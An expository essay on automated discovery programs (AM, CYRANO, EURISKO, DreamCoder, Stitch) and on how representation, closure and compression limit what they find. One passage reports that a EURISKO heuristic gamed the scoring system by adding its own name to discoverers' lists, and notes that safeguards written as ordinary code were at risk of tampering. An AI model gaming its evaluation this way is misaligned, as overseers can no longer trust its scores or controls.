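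According to Haase, the number of possible concepts with closure grows exponentially with the number of rounds. It grows even faster if every ordered pair of concepts yields a new one. In that case, 115 concepts become 13,340 after one round, about 178 million after two, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ after three.

Haase gives two examples of AM's heuristics that worked properly, and he doesn't claim that AM as a whole lacked closure. One heuristic defines the overlap of two categories when some but not most members of the first belong to the second. The other restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. Both produce ordinary categories or operations, to which the same heuristics can apply again.

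CANONIZE produced AM's largest single advance, from collections to numbers, but AM used it successfully only once. Its definition in the thesis is very general and should also apply, for example, to the test of whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The function f would then replace each number with its remainder, so 7 and 10 would both become 1, and the step that produced numbers would now produce clock arithmetic.

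According to Haase, CANONIZE's code was much narrower than its definition. It recognised only a few relations that come from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering items. The items in a bag of T's are all identical, so such changes have no differences between items to reveal. CANONIZE had therefore turned collections into objects that it could not process, and Haase concludes that this first success made it obsolete.

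Haase had pointed out a second fault in 1986. The same-size test sorts all bags into groups by size. CANONIZE used these groups to construct f but never recorded them as a concept, keeping only f and the bags of T's, so no other part of AM could examine the groups or define operations on them. Haase notes that when Lenat chose the name "Numbers", he supplied the interpretation that readers naturally adopt, in which the bag (T, T, T) stands for all collections of three things.

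The argument explains well why CANONIZE ran only once, but it explains less well why AM as a whole halted. AM's rule for repeating an operation had closure, since it produced multiplication and then exponentiation, yet AM did nothing with exponentiation. Composition also had closure, which led AM to build ever longer compositions of composition with itself. Haase claims only that heuristics like CANONIZE "contributed significantly" to the failure. Repairing CANONIZE in the original program and changing nothing else would test the argument directly.

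### The repair in CYRANO

CYRANO replaces CANONIZE with an operation that creates categories of related objects. Given a relation such as "has the same size as", the operation maps each object to the category of everything related to it. For example, it maps a list of five items to the category of all lists with five items. These categories are full concepts, which CYRANO stores in the same form as the concepts it started with.

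Operations on the old objects carry over to the new ones. Joining a list of two items to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition on the categories. Every new concept in CYRANO is either a category or a mapping between categories, and CYRANO can build further concepts from both. In principle, it can therefore group the numbers it has made by remainder to get clock arithmetic, or look for structure in pairs of numbers to get fractions.

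In 1986, Haase reported that CYRANO could start from operations on sets and arrive at numbers and several operations on them. In 1987, he was still expecting it to find clock arithmetic and fractions. His repair removes the fault in CANONIZE by design, but he had not yet shown that it leads to more discoveries.

Restoring closure left Haase with a much larger number of possible concepts to search. One method he had implemented applies a proposed grouping to a random sample of objects and measures the size of the resulting groups. If each group contains a large share of the sample, the groups overlap heavily and do little to distinguish the objects, so CYRANO discards the grouping. He described his other ideas for reducing the search as speculation because the program had not advanced far enough to test them.

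### Whether the primitives were the limit

Lisp could still express more mathematics when AM halted. Clock arithmetic and fractions both have short Lisp definitions, and neither appears among the results Lenat reports. The common explanation that AM had exhausted its primitives is therefore wrong if it means that Lisp could express nothing further.

A more careful version of the claim is that AM's own methods for changing and combining definitions might not have been able to produce every Lisp function. But these methods included composition, repetition and running an operation backwards, which means searching for an input that gives a required output. Mathematicians can define every computable function on the whole numbers by applying operations much like these to a few basic functions. AM's methods may therefore have been universal too. Proving this would require knowing the exact code,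 which Ritchie and Hanna found the published account did not make clear.

The starting concepts still had a large effect on what AM found. Lenat once ran the program with the concept of equality deleted. Lisp could still express equality in a few lines, but AM never rebuilt the concept and never reached numbers. It spent the run producing dull results about different kinds of collection. When Lenat added the Cartesian product, which forms all pairs of items from two sets, AM found multiplication sooner and spent more time on it. He suspected that AM could recover from a deletion if it ran long enough, but he had not shown this.

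In another experiment, Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, including points, lines, angles and triangles, but no new heuristics. AM then defined congruent and similar triangles. By his measure, it advanced one level in geometry and then stopped. The new primitives gave AM a new subject but did not remove whatever had kept it from advancing further.

In the experiments with equality and with random choice of tasks, AM failed to find concepts that Lisp could express, which points to a limit of search. CANONIZE had a limit of closure, since more computing time would have let AM examine more candidates but would not have made CANONIZE accept numbers. The heuristics had a similar problem. AM built new concepts easily but could hardly build new rules for handling them, and its search lost direction as the concepts multiplied.

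Lenat responded by treating heuristics as another subject for a program to explore, as AM had explored sets and numbers. He and Brown later reported that this had seemed straightforward but turned out to be much harder.

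## EURISKO: a program that extends its own representation language

In 1976, Lenat began work on EURISKO, the successor to AM. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, then rose slightly when Lenat added heuristics by hand. Lenat wanted EURISKO to find such heuristics itself by changing and combining old ones, as AM had done with definitions.

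This did not work for several years. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that "time after time, the results were terrible". He eventually blamed the form in which he had written the heuristics.

### Why changes to heuristics failed

Each heuristic had its own frame, but two slots determined nearly everything it did. IF held the code that tested whether the heuristic applied, and THEN held the code that carried it out. These blocks of Lisp averaged about 60 lines, and many were longer than a page. EURISKO's operators for altering code worked best on pieces of about two lines.

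AM's short definition of a set of sets checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. But a 60-line program has many parts that depend on one another, and Lenat found that a random change to such code usually causes an error.

AM had begun to have the same problem. As it built concepts out of other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its operators rarely produced useful results from the longer ones. This differs from the lack of closure that Haase found in CANONIZE, because AM's operators still accepted the longer definitions as input.

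Lenat lists four possible remedies: new operators, new heuristics to guide them, a new set of slots or programming primitives that would make the definitions short again, and a human partner. He started with new heuristics and did not consider changing the representation until 1979, but he came to think the last two remedies were the most powerful.

### A language that people engineered

Lenat and his colleagues searched the IF and THEN blocks for code that many heuristics shared. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before they finished. The researchers defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the messages into it, and deleted the printing commands from the THEN blocks. They repeated this for other kinds of tests and actions until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3.

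One heuristic from EURISKO's later work on chip design tells the program to simulate the random thermal motion of electric charges when it simulates a device. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), print its frame, which includes these slots:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| IfSimulating | Physical device |
| IfTrulyRelevant | Test for more than one kind of material |
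| ThenCompute | Code that works out how far charges penetrate neighbouring regions |
| ThenAnalyze | Code that works out what happens at each boundary |
| ThenFillInEntries | Code that records the device's behaviour |

The program can tell from a slot's name what sort of code belongs there. An entry under ThenDefineNewConcepts, for instance, is always a series of commands that create frames, and should take about 10 seconds for each one. An operator that alters the entry can therefore keep to the right format. Lenat says that changes to code in this form made sense almost all the time, whereas changes to large blocks almost never did.

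EURISKO once applied a heuristic to itself. The heuristic was to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time, which was true of the heuristic too. One of the versions EURISKO produced had two small changes and was also a reasonable rule. It was to look for *extreme* specialisations of anything that *usually* just takes up a lot of time.

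Some changes still failed, but the program could learn from them. In one heuristic, EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" in a quick preliminary test of relevance. The new version passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It kept one rule, which was never to replace "and" with "or" in an If slot.

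People supplied most of this language. Lenat writes that they had "engineered" the match between its form and its subject, partly by design and partly by evolution, much as John McCarthy had done for mathematics when he designed Lisp. The slots still contained Lisp, so the language could express only heuristics that Lisp could already express. But it made search easier, because useful heuristics could be reached more easily through small changes.

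The evidence suggests but does not prove that the slots caused the improvement. Lenat gives no count of useful heuristics before and after the change, and he altered much else in the program over those six years. His closest approach to a controlled comparison is EURISKO's work on its own Lisp functions, which succeeded only with functions he had already divided into slots. Another clue is that very few of the successful new heuristics had changes to their Then parts, which still contained long pieces of code. Lenat and colleagues did not know whether this was a defect or a general fact about heuristics.

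It may now be possible to test this directly by merging the slots back into large blocks and counting how many useful heuristics the same operators then produce. Lenat's source files were password-protected until his death, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The programmer seveno4 has since published a version that runs on a modern revival of Interlisp, in the public code repository *EURISKO*.

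A discovery program can closely connect the form of its representation to its meaning without using slots. Haase agreed that the program needs this connection, but in the later version of CYRANO he abandoned frames and relied on categories and mappings instead.

### How EURISKO created new slots

In EURISKO, each kind of slot had its own frame, which recorded information such as which concepts could have that slot and what sort of entry it could hold. Heuristics could therefore examine slots and define new ones, as they did with any other concept.

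While EURISKO was designing chips, its Parts slot became overloaded. Earlier concepts had few parts, but some of the new devices had dozens or even hundreds. One heuristic compared the average number of entries in each kind of slot, counting only frames that had entries in that slot. If a slot's average was three times the average for all slots, the heuristic proposed a task to find more specialised slots that could divide up the entries. Parts met this condition, so the task went on the agenda.

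When EURISKO reached the task, it applied another heuristic for finding a set of tests that together covered all the entries. The suggested tests grouped entries by syntactic type, use, kind of definition, structure or topic. Syntactic type worked because gates, doped regions, channel regions and wires each had a recognisable format. EURISKO replaced Parts with separate slots called Gates, DopedRegions and so on, and moved the entries into them. It could then adapt any heuristic for parts in general to apply only to gates.

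This gave gates a fixed place in each device's description, so a heuristic could refer to them without first searching a long list. EURISKO could already recognise gates, so the concept itself was not new.

New slots could also lead to further slots, which is closure applied to the representation language. Lenat and colleagues report that many heuristics contained code that computed a set of objects and stored it under the name SpaceToUse. EURISKO defined a slot that needed only the expression for the set and did the storing automatically. Many entries in this new slot had the same form, "the subset of these objects that are of that kind", so EURISKO defined a still narrower slot that needed only the two names.

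It isn't always clear how much of this the program did. The article on chip design credits EURISKO with creating IfSimulating after many heuristics turned out to contain the same test. But Lenat's 1983 paper lists IfSimulating among 146 concepts that people added by hand for a wargame, and the work on that game came before the chip design work. The chip design article also describes some of the slot creation as "semi-automatic".

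Lenat reports that in mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts. In about 500 hours, it considered another thousand and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. Three of the slots recorded that a new function was constant, returned its input unchanged, or was the same as the function it came from. All three cases had come up often. But the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

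Lenat says that defining slots for a particular subject "happened rarely", but he believed it was one of the most important things EURISKO could do in the long range. As a program moves into new subjects, descriptions that used to be short become long again, and its operators stop working well. A program that cannot revise its slots would eventually need people to revise them.

EURISKO was less successful at changing other parts of itself. Lenat had represented its control procedure as a set of concepts so that the program could modify it, but every attempt produced bugs. One new heuristic also exploited the scoring system, reaching a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture. EURISKO could have tampered with any safeguard written as ordinary code in the same way, so Lenat set aside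 a small amount of code that it could not modify. This precaution also matters for present-day systems that alter their own code.

During the wargame project, Lenat also checked the output about every 12 hours, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded some he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the program's success in that game.

### The change of level in chip design

The chip project began in July 1981. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had helped develop a way to build circuits in several layers, but nobody yet knew how best to use the third dimension. Lenat and colleagues first described devices in terms of charge carriers, the electrons and "holes" (missing electrons) that carry current through silicon. EURISKO could place regions of silicon with different impurities side by side and apply electric fields to them.

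At this level, it quickly produced two standard kinds of transistor, the MOSFET and the bipolar transistor, and the junction diode, which lets current flow in one direction. The researchers were not surprised, because they had chosen the primitives so that well-known devices would have short descriptions. Finding new physical effects would have required many more equations and rules for when to use each.

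Gibbons decided this level of description was too low. Lenat's 1983 paper says the team moved to conduction paths, but the earlier article describes an extra step. The researchers briefly considered recording only which points were connected, but rejected this because many designs that looked efficient could not exist as physical shapes. They settled on an intermediate level, in which a device is a three-dimensional stack of equal-sized tiles. A tile can be metal, insulator, channel material, or silicon with n-type or p-type impurities.

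Two rules determine how current flows. If a channel tile lies between two n tiles and has a metal tile above or below it, a high voltage on the metal connects the n tiles. If the channel lies between two p tiles, a low voltage on the metal connects them.

EURISKO first combined tiles blindly. Thousands of hours of computing produced almost nothing of value except a compact memory cell, which the program found by accident. EURISKO had introduced a bug into its own code that joined the right edge of the design to the left edge upside down. The cell would work if built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, but was impractical to manufacture.

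The researchers then let EURISKO use about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its work in other subjects. One was to make a valuable structure more symmetrical. An ordinary transistor has an n tile on either side of a channel and a metal tile above it. EURISKO applied the heuristic by adding a second metal tile below the channel. The n tiles then connect if either metal tile is high, which is OR. The same design with p tiles instead of n tiles connects unless both metal tiles are high, which is NAND.

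The twelfth device combines the two. It has n tiles on two opposite sides of the channel, p tiles on the other two sides, and metal above and below, so it computes OR and NAND at the same time. The researchers had not expected such a small device to do this. Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982 and confirmed that it worked.

Blind search took 0.9 seconds per device, and about one device in 10,000 was valuable, according to the article. Search guided by heuristics took about 30 seconds per device, and about one in 10 was valuable. By these figures, finding a valuable device took about two and a half hours with blind search and about five minutes with heuristics.

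The figures are rough, however. Elsewhere the article puts the success rate of blind search below one in a billion, but the runs could not have measured this directly because 1,000 hours is enough for only about 4 million devices. According to Lenat's later paper, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, so the early success of guided search probably did not last.

The move to tiles made the language coarser. The tile rules treat every transistor as an on-off switch, so they cannot identify a device that is useful for how it amplifies a signal. In exchange, thousands of designs that differed at the level of charge carriers became a single arrangement of tiles, leaving far fewer designs to search. But the blind runs had shown that the tile level was not enough without heuristics.

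The researchers chose to switch to tiles, and EURISKO adapted within a week. Its own rules could divide the list of a device's parts, but switching to tiles required different parts and different rules for how they behave.

### What a Newtonian simulator cannot reveal

The lack of equations at the level of charge carriers was a separate problem from the choice of primitives. EURISKO could have described an unusual pattern of impurities, but it had no way to find out how the resulting device would behave, so a richer language for describing devices would not have helped.

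Lenat similarly argues that a program that experiments only in a simulator can only reformulate the knowledge that went into it. In a simulator based on Newton's physics, it might discover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's, which express the same mechanics in terms of energy, but it would not discover Einstein's.

Suppose a train moves at 60 percent of the speed of light, and someone on it throws a ball forward at 60 percent of the speed of light relative to the train. A Newtonian simulator adds the speeds and returns 120 percent. According to Einstein, the result is about 88 percent. If u and v are the two speeds as fractions of the speed of light, his formula is

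(u + v) / (1 + uv).

A program with addition, multiplication and division can express this formula and could find it with a short search. But any test on fast objects in the simulator would count against the formula, and the program would be right to reject it given that evidence.

This is a *limit of evidence*, distinct from the limits of expression, search and closure. A researcher could test for it by replacing the Newtonian simulator with a relativistic one while keeping the program's language the same. If the program then found Einstein's formula, its language had not been the obstacle. AIXI with a dogmatic prior also lacked evidence, but it could have obtained it by acting differently, whereas no action inside a Newtonian simulator gives a relativistic result.

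A program can still discover things that the simulator's designers did not know. EURISKO designed fleets for the science-fiction wargame Traveller, whose rules filled more than a hundred pages, and won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This advantage came from the game's rules, not from any fact about real ships. Lenat acknowledged that most of EURISKO's findings were loopholes of this kind.

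Gibbons's laboratory provided evidence from outside the simulator, but EURISKO could not run the laboratory. *The Nature of Heuristics*, a companion report, calls the need for data the most restrictive condition on such programs, because computers could collect data automatically in very few fields. A program might propose promising experiments in molecular biology, but people would have to carry them out.

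## DreamCoder: a library that grows out of its own solutions

In EURISKO, people found and named the code that many heuristics shared. DreamCoder automates this step. It solves programming problems, looks for shared code in its solutions, and adds that code to its language as new functions. It can then use these functions to write later solutions and to define more functions.

Ellis and colleagues give DreamCoder a base language of primitives and a set of problems, usually 100 to 200. Most problems consist of a few inputs with the correct outputs. For example, one problem pairs [1 2 3] with [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] with [8 6 8], so the program has to double every number in a list. The base language must in principle be able to express a solution to every problem. Some problems must be easy enough to solve with very short programs, and their solutions must contain abstractions that help with the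 harder ones. Easy problems about lists, for instance, would not prepare the system for hard problems about graphs.

### Solving, abstracting and dreaming

DreamCoder repeats three phases. In the "wake" phase, it keeps its library fixed and searches for a program that solves each problem. The objective is to find the program ρ that maximises

P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L),

where x is the problem and L is the current library. For list problems, the first factor is 1 if ρ gives the right output for every example and 0 otherwise. The second factor is the probability of ρ under the library, which generally falls as ρ gets longer, so the objective favours short, correct programs. A neural network estimates which programs are most likely to solve the problem, and DreamCoder tries them in that order until time runs out. It keeps up to five solutions to each problem.

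In the "abstraction" phase, DreamCoder keeps the solutions fixed and changes the library. It minimises the total description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the library plus the number needed to write down the solutions using that library. A new function must therefore shorten the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.

In the "dreaming" phase, DreamCoder trains the network to predict the most probable program that solves a given problem. A few hundred problems are too few for this, so DreamCoder generates more. It assembles random programs from the library, runs them on inputs taken from the real problems, and searches for the most probable program that produces each set of outputs. It then trains the network on an equal mix of these generated problems and real ones it has already solved. As the library improves, the random programs become more like realistic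 solutions, so the network trains on better examples.

Many programs compute the same thing, such as x and x + 0, or (1 + 1) + 1 and 1 + (1 + 1). DreamCoder trains the network only on the most probable version, so the network also learns to use one form consistently. In one test on simple sums, 31.9 percent of sampled programs added zero after training on whichever program had generated the problem, compared with 2.5 percent after training on the most probable one.

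### How refactoring exposes shared code

Two programs can share an idea without sharing a piece of code that can be cut out and named. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number, and both are written in a language that has recursion but no built-in loops. Both return the empty list if their input is empty. Otherwise, the doubling program computes *first + first*, where *first* is the first item, and puts the answer in front of the result for the rest of the list. The other program does the same with *first − 1*. These two expressions are in the middle of the code and refer to an item that exists only inside the recursion, so they can't be supplied from outside as they are.

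DreamCoder gets around this by rewriting programs before it compares them. Running a function on an input means substituting the input into its body. DreamCoder does this in reverse, working out which functions and inputs could have produced a given expression. For example, 5 + 5 could come from giving 5 to any of four functions: x + x, x + 5, 5 + x, or a function that ignores x and returns 5 + 5.

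In the same way, *first + first* becomes the function z + z applied to *first*, and *first − 1* becomes the function z − 1 applied to *first*. The parts that differ are now complete functions, which a program can receive as inputs. The rest of the code is identical in both programs, and it is the operation programmers call *map*, which applies a given function to every item in a list. Once *map* is in the library, each solution needs only *map* and the function to apply.

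DreamCoder limits the number of reversed steps, usually to three, but each of these two programs still has about 10¹⁴ refactorings. DreamCoder stores the alternatives at the points where the refactorings differ. For example, an expression that has "5 or x" on both sides of a plus sign represents four programs, and 40 such points would represent about a trillion. A structure with a million nodes can hold all 10¹⁴ refactorings. DreamCoder computes it in minutes, whereas listing the refactorings one by one would take centuries.

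### The sorting program

For list problems, DreamCoder started with 20 primitives, including arithmetic, *map*, *fold* (which combines the items of a list into one result, such as their sum), and tests for prime numbers and perfect squares. None of them sorted a list or found its largest item.

DreamCoder first learned *filter*, which keeps only the items that pass a test. It used *filter* to define a function that finds the largest item in a list, and then used both to define a function that finds the *n*th largest. After six rounds of learning, it found a program that sorts a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Ellis and colleagues report that this program makes five function calls and took less than 10 minutes to find. Written using only the starting primitives, the same program makes 32 calls, and they estimate that a brute-force search for it would take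 more than 10⁷² years.

Most of the difference comes from the shorter program. If a program is just a sequence of calls, and every function is equally plausible at each step, then 20 choices at each of 32 steps give 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, possible programs. DreamCoder added about 20 functions, which doubled the choices to 40 but shortened the program to five steps, leaving 40⁵, or about 10⁸, possible programs.

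This count is too low to explain the estimate of 10⁷² years. In another test, plain enumeration tried up to 400 million programs in 24 hours. At that rate, trying 4 × 10⁴¹ programs would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, which is still far too long to be practical. The gap may exist because the count leaves out the choice of variables. With 64 choices instead of 32, the search would take about 10⁷² years. With the library, trying 10⁸ programs at the same rate would take about six hours, so the network's guidance probably also helped to bring the search under 10 minutes.

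### Why the library adds nothing to the expressive span

DreamCoder defines each function in its library using only primitives and the functions it had already added.

Every program in the extended language has an equivalent in the starting language. Replacing every occurrence of fₙ with its definition does not change what a program computes, and the only library functions it can then contain are f₁ to fₙ₋₁. Doing the same for fₙ₋₁, and so on down to f₁, leaves only primitives. The extended language also contains every program in the starting language, so the two have the same span.

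The proof works because no definition contains its own name. If one did, replacing the name with the definition would put the name back, and the process would never end. DreamCoder's functions can still repeat steps through primitives such as *fold* or a general recursion operator. In some weaker languages, a name that refers to itself cannot be eliminated and enlarges the span.

Replacing named functions with their definitions can make a program exponentially longer. For example, a library could start from a primitive g and define f₁(x) as g(g(x)), f₂(x) as f₁(f₁(x)), and so on, so that each function applies the previous one twice. Fully expanded, fₙ contains 2ⁿ copies of g. Thirty such definitions contain only 60 calls in total, but f₃₀ expands into 1,073,741,824 copies of g.

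A program written in primitives can be shorter than the fully expanded one, because DreamCoder's base language lets a program define its own functions. The program could state the 30 definitions once and then call them, so the shortest version without the library is at most roughly as long as the library and the short program combined. The library corresponds to the interpreter in the invariance theorem, and its length is the constant. Solving a single problem without the library means finding all those definitions again as part of one much longer search.

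### Starting from Lisp, and from lists to physics

Ellis and colleagues also tested whether DreamCoder could learn *map* and *fold* on its own. They gave it an operator that lets a function call itself, plus twelve basic operations and constants that existed in some form in the Lisp of 1959, such as taking the first item of a list, adding, and testing for equality. AM built its concepts from similar material. The researchers used 20 problems of the kind found in introductory programming courses.

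DreamCoder solved all 20 problems in about five days on 64 processors. It first learned *fold*, then the reverse operation, *unfold*, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined all its other recursive functions from these two, including *map* and a function for the length of a list. The researchers left out the neural network because 20 problems are too few to train it on such abstract material. EC2, an earlier system from the same group, had a simpler way of extracting functions. It learned 14 functions, which were less general than DreamCoder's 11, and could not solve the harder problems, which involved combining two lists.

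A third experiment tested whether DreamCoder could learn the language of physics from general list operations. Ellis and colleagues took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American exams and generated numerical examples from each. DreamCoder first learned operations on vectors, such as addition and the dot product. It then learned a general formula for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

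After eight rounds, DreamCoder had solved 56 of the 60 problems (93.3 percent) in its best run and an average of 84.3 percent over five runs. EC2 averaged 81.1 percent over three runs, so the improved method made only a small difference here.

The three experiments had quite different starting points:

| Problems | What the base language contained | What DreamCoder learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | *Map*, *fold*, arithmetic, tests for primes and squares | *Filter*, largest item, *n*th largest item |
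| Basic programming | Recursion, simple list operations, addition and subtraction | *Fold*, *unfold*, *map*, length of a list |
| Physics | *Map*, *fold*, other list operations, arithmetic | Vector operations, inverse-square formula |

In physics, the form of the data also helped. Ellis and colleagues represented vectors as lists of numbers, so an operation that works through a list item by item was already close to vector algebra. They also used Planck units, in which the gravitational constant is 1, so Newton's law of gravitation reduces to the product of two masses divided by the square of the distance. The data came from known equations, so DreamCoder's evidence was limited in the same way as EURISKO's, which came from a simulator.

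The clearest evidence that the library and network help comes from problems that DreamCoder had not practised on. In text editing, it solved 3.7 percent of 108 test problems before training and 79.6 percent afterwards, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. Its primitives were the same both times, so it could already express solutions to the newly solved problems before training, but its search did not find them within the time limit.

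Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with parts removed. When it wrote programs to draw pictures or build towers of blocks, it solved nearly all the test problems with both the library and the network, but never more than 60 percent if either was missing. Across six kinds of problem, the full system did at least as well as every alternative tested, including one that added whole solutions to the library instead of looking for shared parts. DreamCoder tended to solve more problems when its library had more layers of functions, but libraries also gained layers as training went on, so this correlation doesn't show that the layers were the cause.

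DreamCoder has closure over functions, since each new function can become part of later ones. But it does not invent new types of data, and Ellis and colleagues call learning them part of a "major open challenge". Its abstraction phase therefore can't make a change like the switch to tiles in EURISKO's chip design.

### Compression as the test of an abstraction

DreamCoder keeps an abstraction if it shortens the description of the solutions by more than the length of its own definition. Shortening a solution's description also makes it easier to find. At most 1/p programs can have a probability of p or more, so a search in order of decreasing probability finds a program of probability p within 1/p attempts. The description length of that program is log₂(1/p) bits, so each bit saved halves this limit. In the sorting count, a choice among 20 functions takes about 4.3 bits, so 32 choices take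 about 138 bits. A choice among 40 functions takes about 5.3 bits, so five choices take about 27 bits. Description length therefore accounts for both the options that a new function adds to each choice and the number of choices it removes.

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate the tradeoff with three programs that contain the expressions

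3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x), and 3 + x × (2 + 1).

All three programs have the form 3 + a × b. Naming this form replaces three symbols with one in each program, which saves six symbols in total. The definition has five symbols, so the net saving is one. If only two programs had this form, the definition would have added more symbols than the name saved.

Their tool, Stitch, looks for the abstraction that saves the most code. It starts with incomplete patterns such as 3 + ?, where the question mark is a blank, and gradually fills in the blanks. Filling a blank can never increase the number of places where the pattern fits, so the total size of the code in those places is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. If Stitch has already found an abstraction that saves more than this limit, it discards the pattern and all its completions.

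Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on solutions saved from DreamCoder's experiments. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction phase and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries compressed the solutions at least as well as DreamCoder's for drawing, tower building, text editing and physics. They usually compressed list solutions better, but sometimes did worse because Stitch alone cannot learn functions like *map* that take other functions as inputs. With one round of DreamCoder's refactoring added, Stitch learned most such functions in less than 2 percent of DreamCoder's computing time.

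Stitch also handled much larger collections. Bowers and colleagues used eight sets of 250 drawing and tower-building programs, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols. DreamCoder found no abstractions in any of them, even with hours of computing and 256 gigabytes of memory. Stitch took at most about 77 seconds to learn up to ten from each set. The abstractions it learned from four fifths of the programs made the remaining fifth between 2.6 and 11.6 times smaller, nearly matching the compression of the programs it had learned from. These tests did not measure how many new problems a system could solve with the libraries.

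This speed depends on the program collection. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the best single abstraction is NP-complete, even if every program is a fixed-length row of symbols. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A larger pattern shortens programs more wherever it fits but fits in fewer places, so finding the best one may require comparing a huge number of combinations. When Bowers and colleagues turned off all of Stitch's rules for discarding patterns, Stitch ran out of time or memory on all eight sets.

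### Compressing past and future tasks

DreamCoder returns to the same set of problems throughout its training, so a function that compresses past solutions is likely to help again. Bowers and colleagues likewise tested Stitch on programs chosen at random from the collections it had learned from. If a system moves on to new kinds of problems as it improves, its past solutions may be a poor guide to which abstractions it will need.

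Two studies from 2026 examined how people handle this. In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to build 14 patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. The participants started with a few simple shapes and seven operations, such as adding one shape to another or reflecting it. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and reuse it in later puzzles. They saved 470 helpers and completed 92.4 percent of the patterns. Search programs without a library solved only the first six patterns within their computing limit, while versions that saved each finished pattern solved all 14.

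Zhao and colleagues also compared the participants with a search program that saved its solutions. The number of candidates the program had to examine for a pattern correlated strongly with how long people took to build it (r = 0.82). The length of the solution in primitives did not reliably predict the time, although people failed more often on patterns with longer solutions. This suggests that human effort depends on how much searching a pattern requires with the current vocabulary. But everyone saw the 14 patterns in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effects of difficulty and practice.

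Hernandez Cano and colleagues used the same task to compare two ways of choosing helpers. Both score a helper by multiplying its size by the number of solutions that contain it. Compression of the past counts only solutions found so far, while compression of the future, which they call "prospective", uses the expected count over the whole sequence, including solutions still to come.

In one experiment, each new pattern modified an earlier one, so saving past solutions worked well. In the other, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden shape, combined in different ways with another shape. The researchers ensured that no pattern in a group was a useful shortcut to the others.

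Suppose the hidden shape takes five symbols and the first solution in a group takes seven. After the first pattern, the whole solution scores 7 and the shape scores 5, so a learner that only compresses past solutions would save the whole solution. Over all four patterns, the shape scores 20, while the first solution still scores 7 because it never occurs again. A learner that predicts the next three patterns will share the shape should save the shape immediately.

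In the first experiment, people's helpers and those of a model based on DreamCoder's method both compressed the full sequence almost as well as helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers stayed close to this ideal and did better than both the DreamCoder-based model's and those written by the language model GPT-5.2. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to test whether a general preference for natural-looking shapes could explain the result.

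Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions to compress future tasks, but the evidence is limited. Their first experiment appears to be the one Zhao and colleagues reported, since the number of patterns, the participants' average age and their accuracy all match. The comparison also used the helpers that about 30 participants saved most often as a group. Pooling filters out individual mistakes, so these helpers may be better than a typical person's library. People may also prefer certain shapes for reasons that a language model working with grids of 0s and 1s does not capture.

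Hernandez Cano and colleagues have not built a program that chooses abstractions in this way. Such a program would need to estimate which problems it will face, and they leave open how. A wrong estimate would fill its library with functions that only slow its searches.

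## Predicate invention: when a new symbol adds expressive power

DreamCoder's library doesn't expand what its language can express, but in some weaker languages, a definition that refers to itself does. Researchers have studied this closely in *inductive logic programming*, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples.

A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation, such as *parent*. The learner receives background knowledge, which is a set of known facts and rules, along with true and false examples of a target predicate. It has to find rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all the true examples and none of the false ones. One such rule is

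grandparent(A, C) ← parent(A, B), parent(B, C).

The arrow means "if", and every condition after it must hold. So A is a grandparent of C if A is a parent of some B who is a parent of C.

Experts have traditionally written the background knowledge by hand, which *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) describes as difficult and expensive. *Predicate invention* lets the learner add predicates of its own. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, define an invented predicate as one that appears in the learned rules but in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. In their example, the learner must define *grandparent* from *mother* and *father*. Without invention, it needs four rules, one for each combination of *mother* and *father*. With invention, it can define a new predicate, *inv*, that covers both, as the word "parent" does. It then needs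 only one rule for *grandparent*. The learner has no examples of *inv*, so it can judge the definition only by whether it gives the right answers about grandparents.

### Names that get around a length limit

Designers often limit the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable. Suppose each rule can have at most two conditions and the background knowledge contains only *parent*. The learner can define *grandparent* but not *great-grandparent*, which takes three parent links. It doesn't help to use *great-grandparent* as a condition in its own rules, because the learner would still have to derive a first case from two parent links. If it invents *grandparent*, however, it needs only one more rule:

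great-grandparent(A, D) ← grandparent(A, C), parent(C, D).

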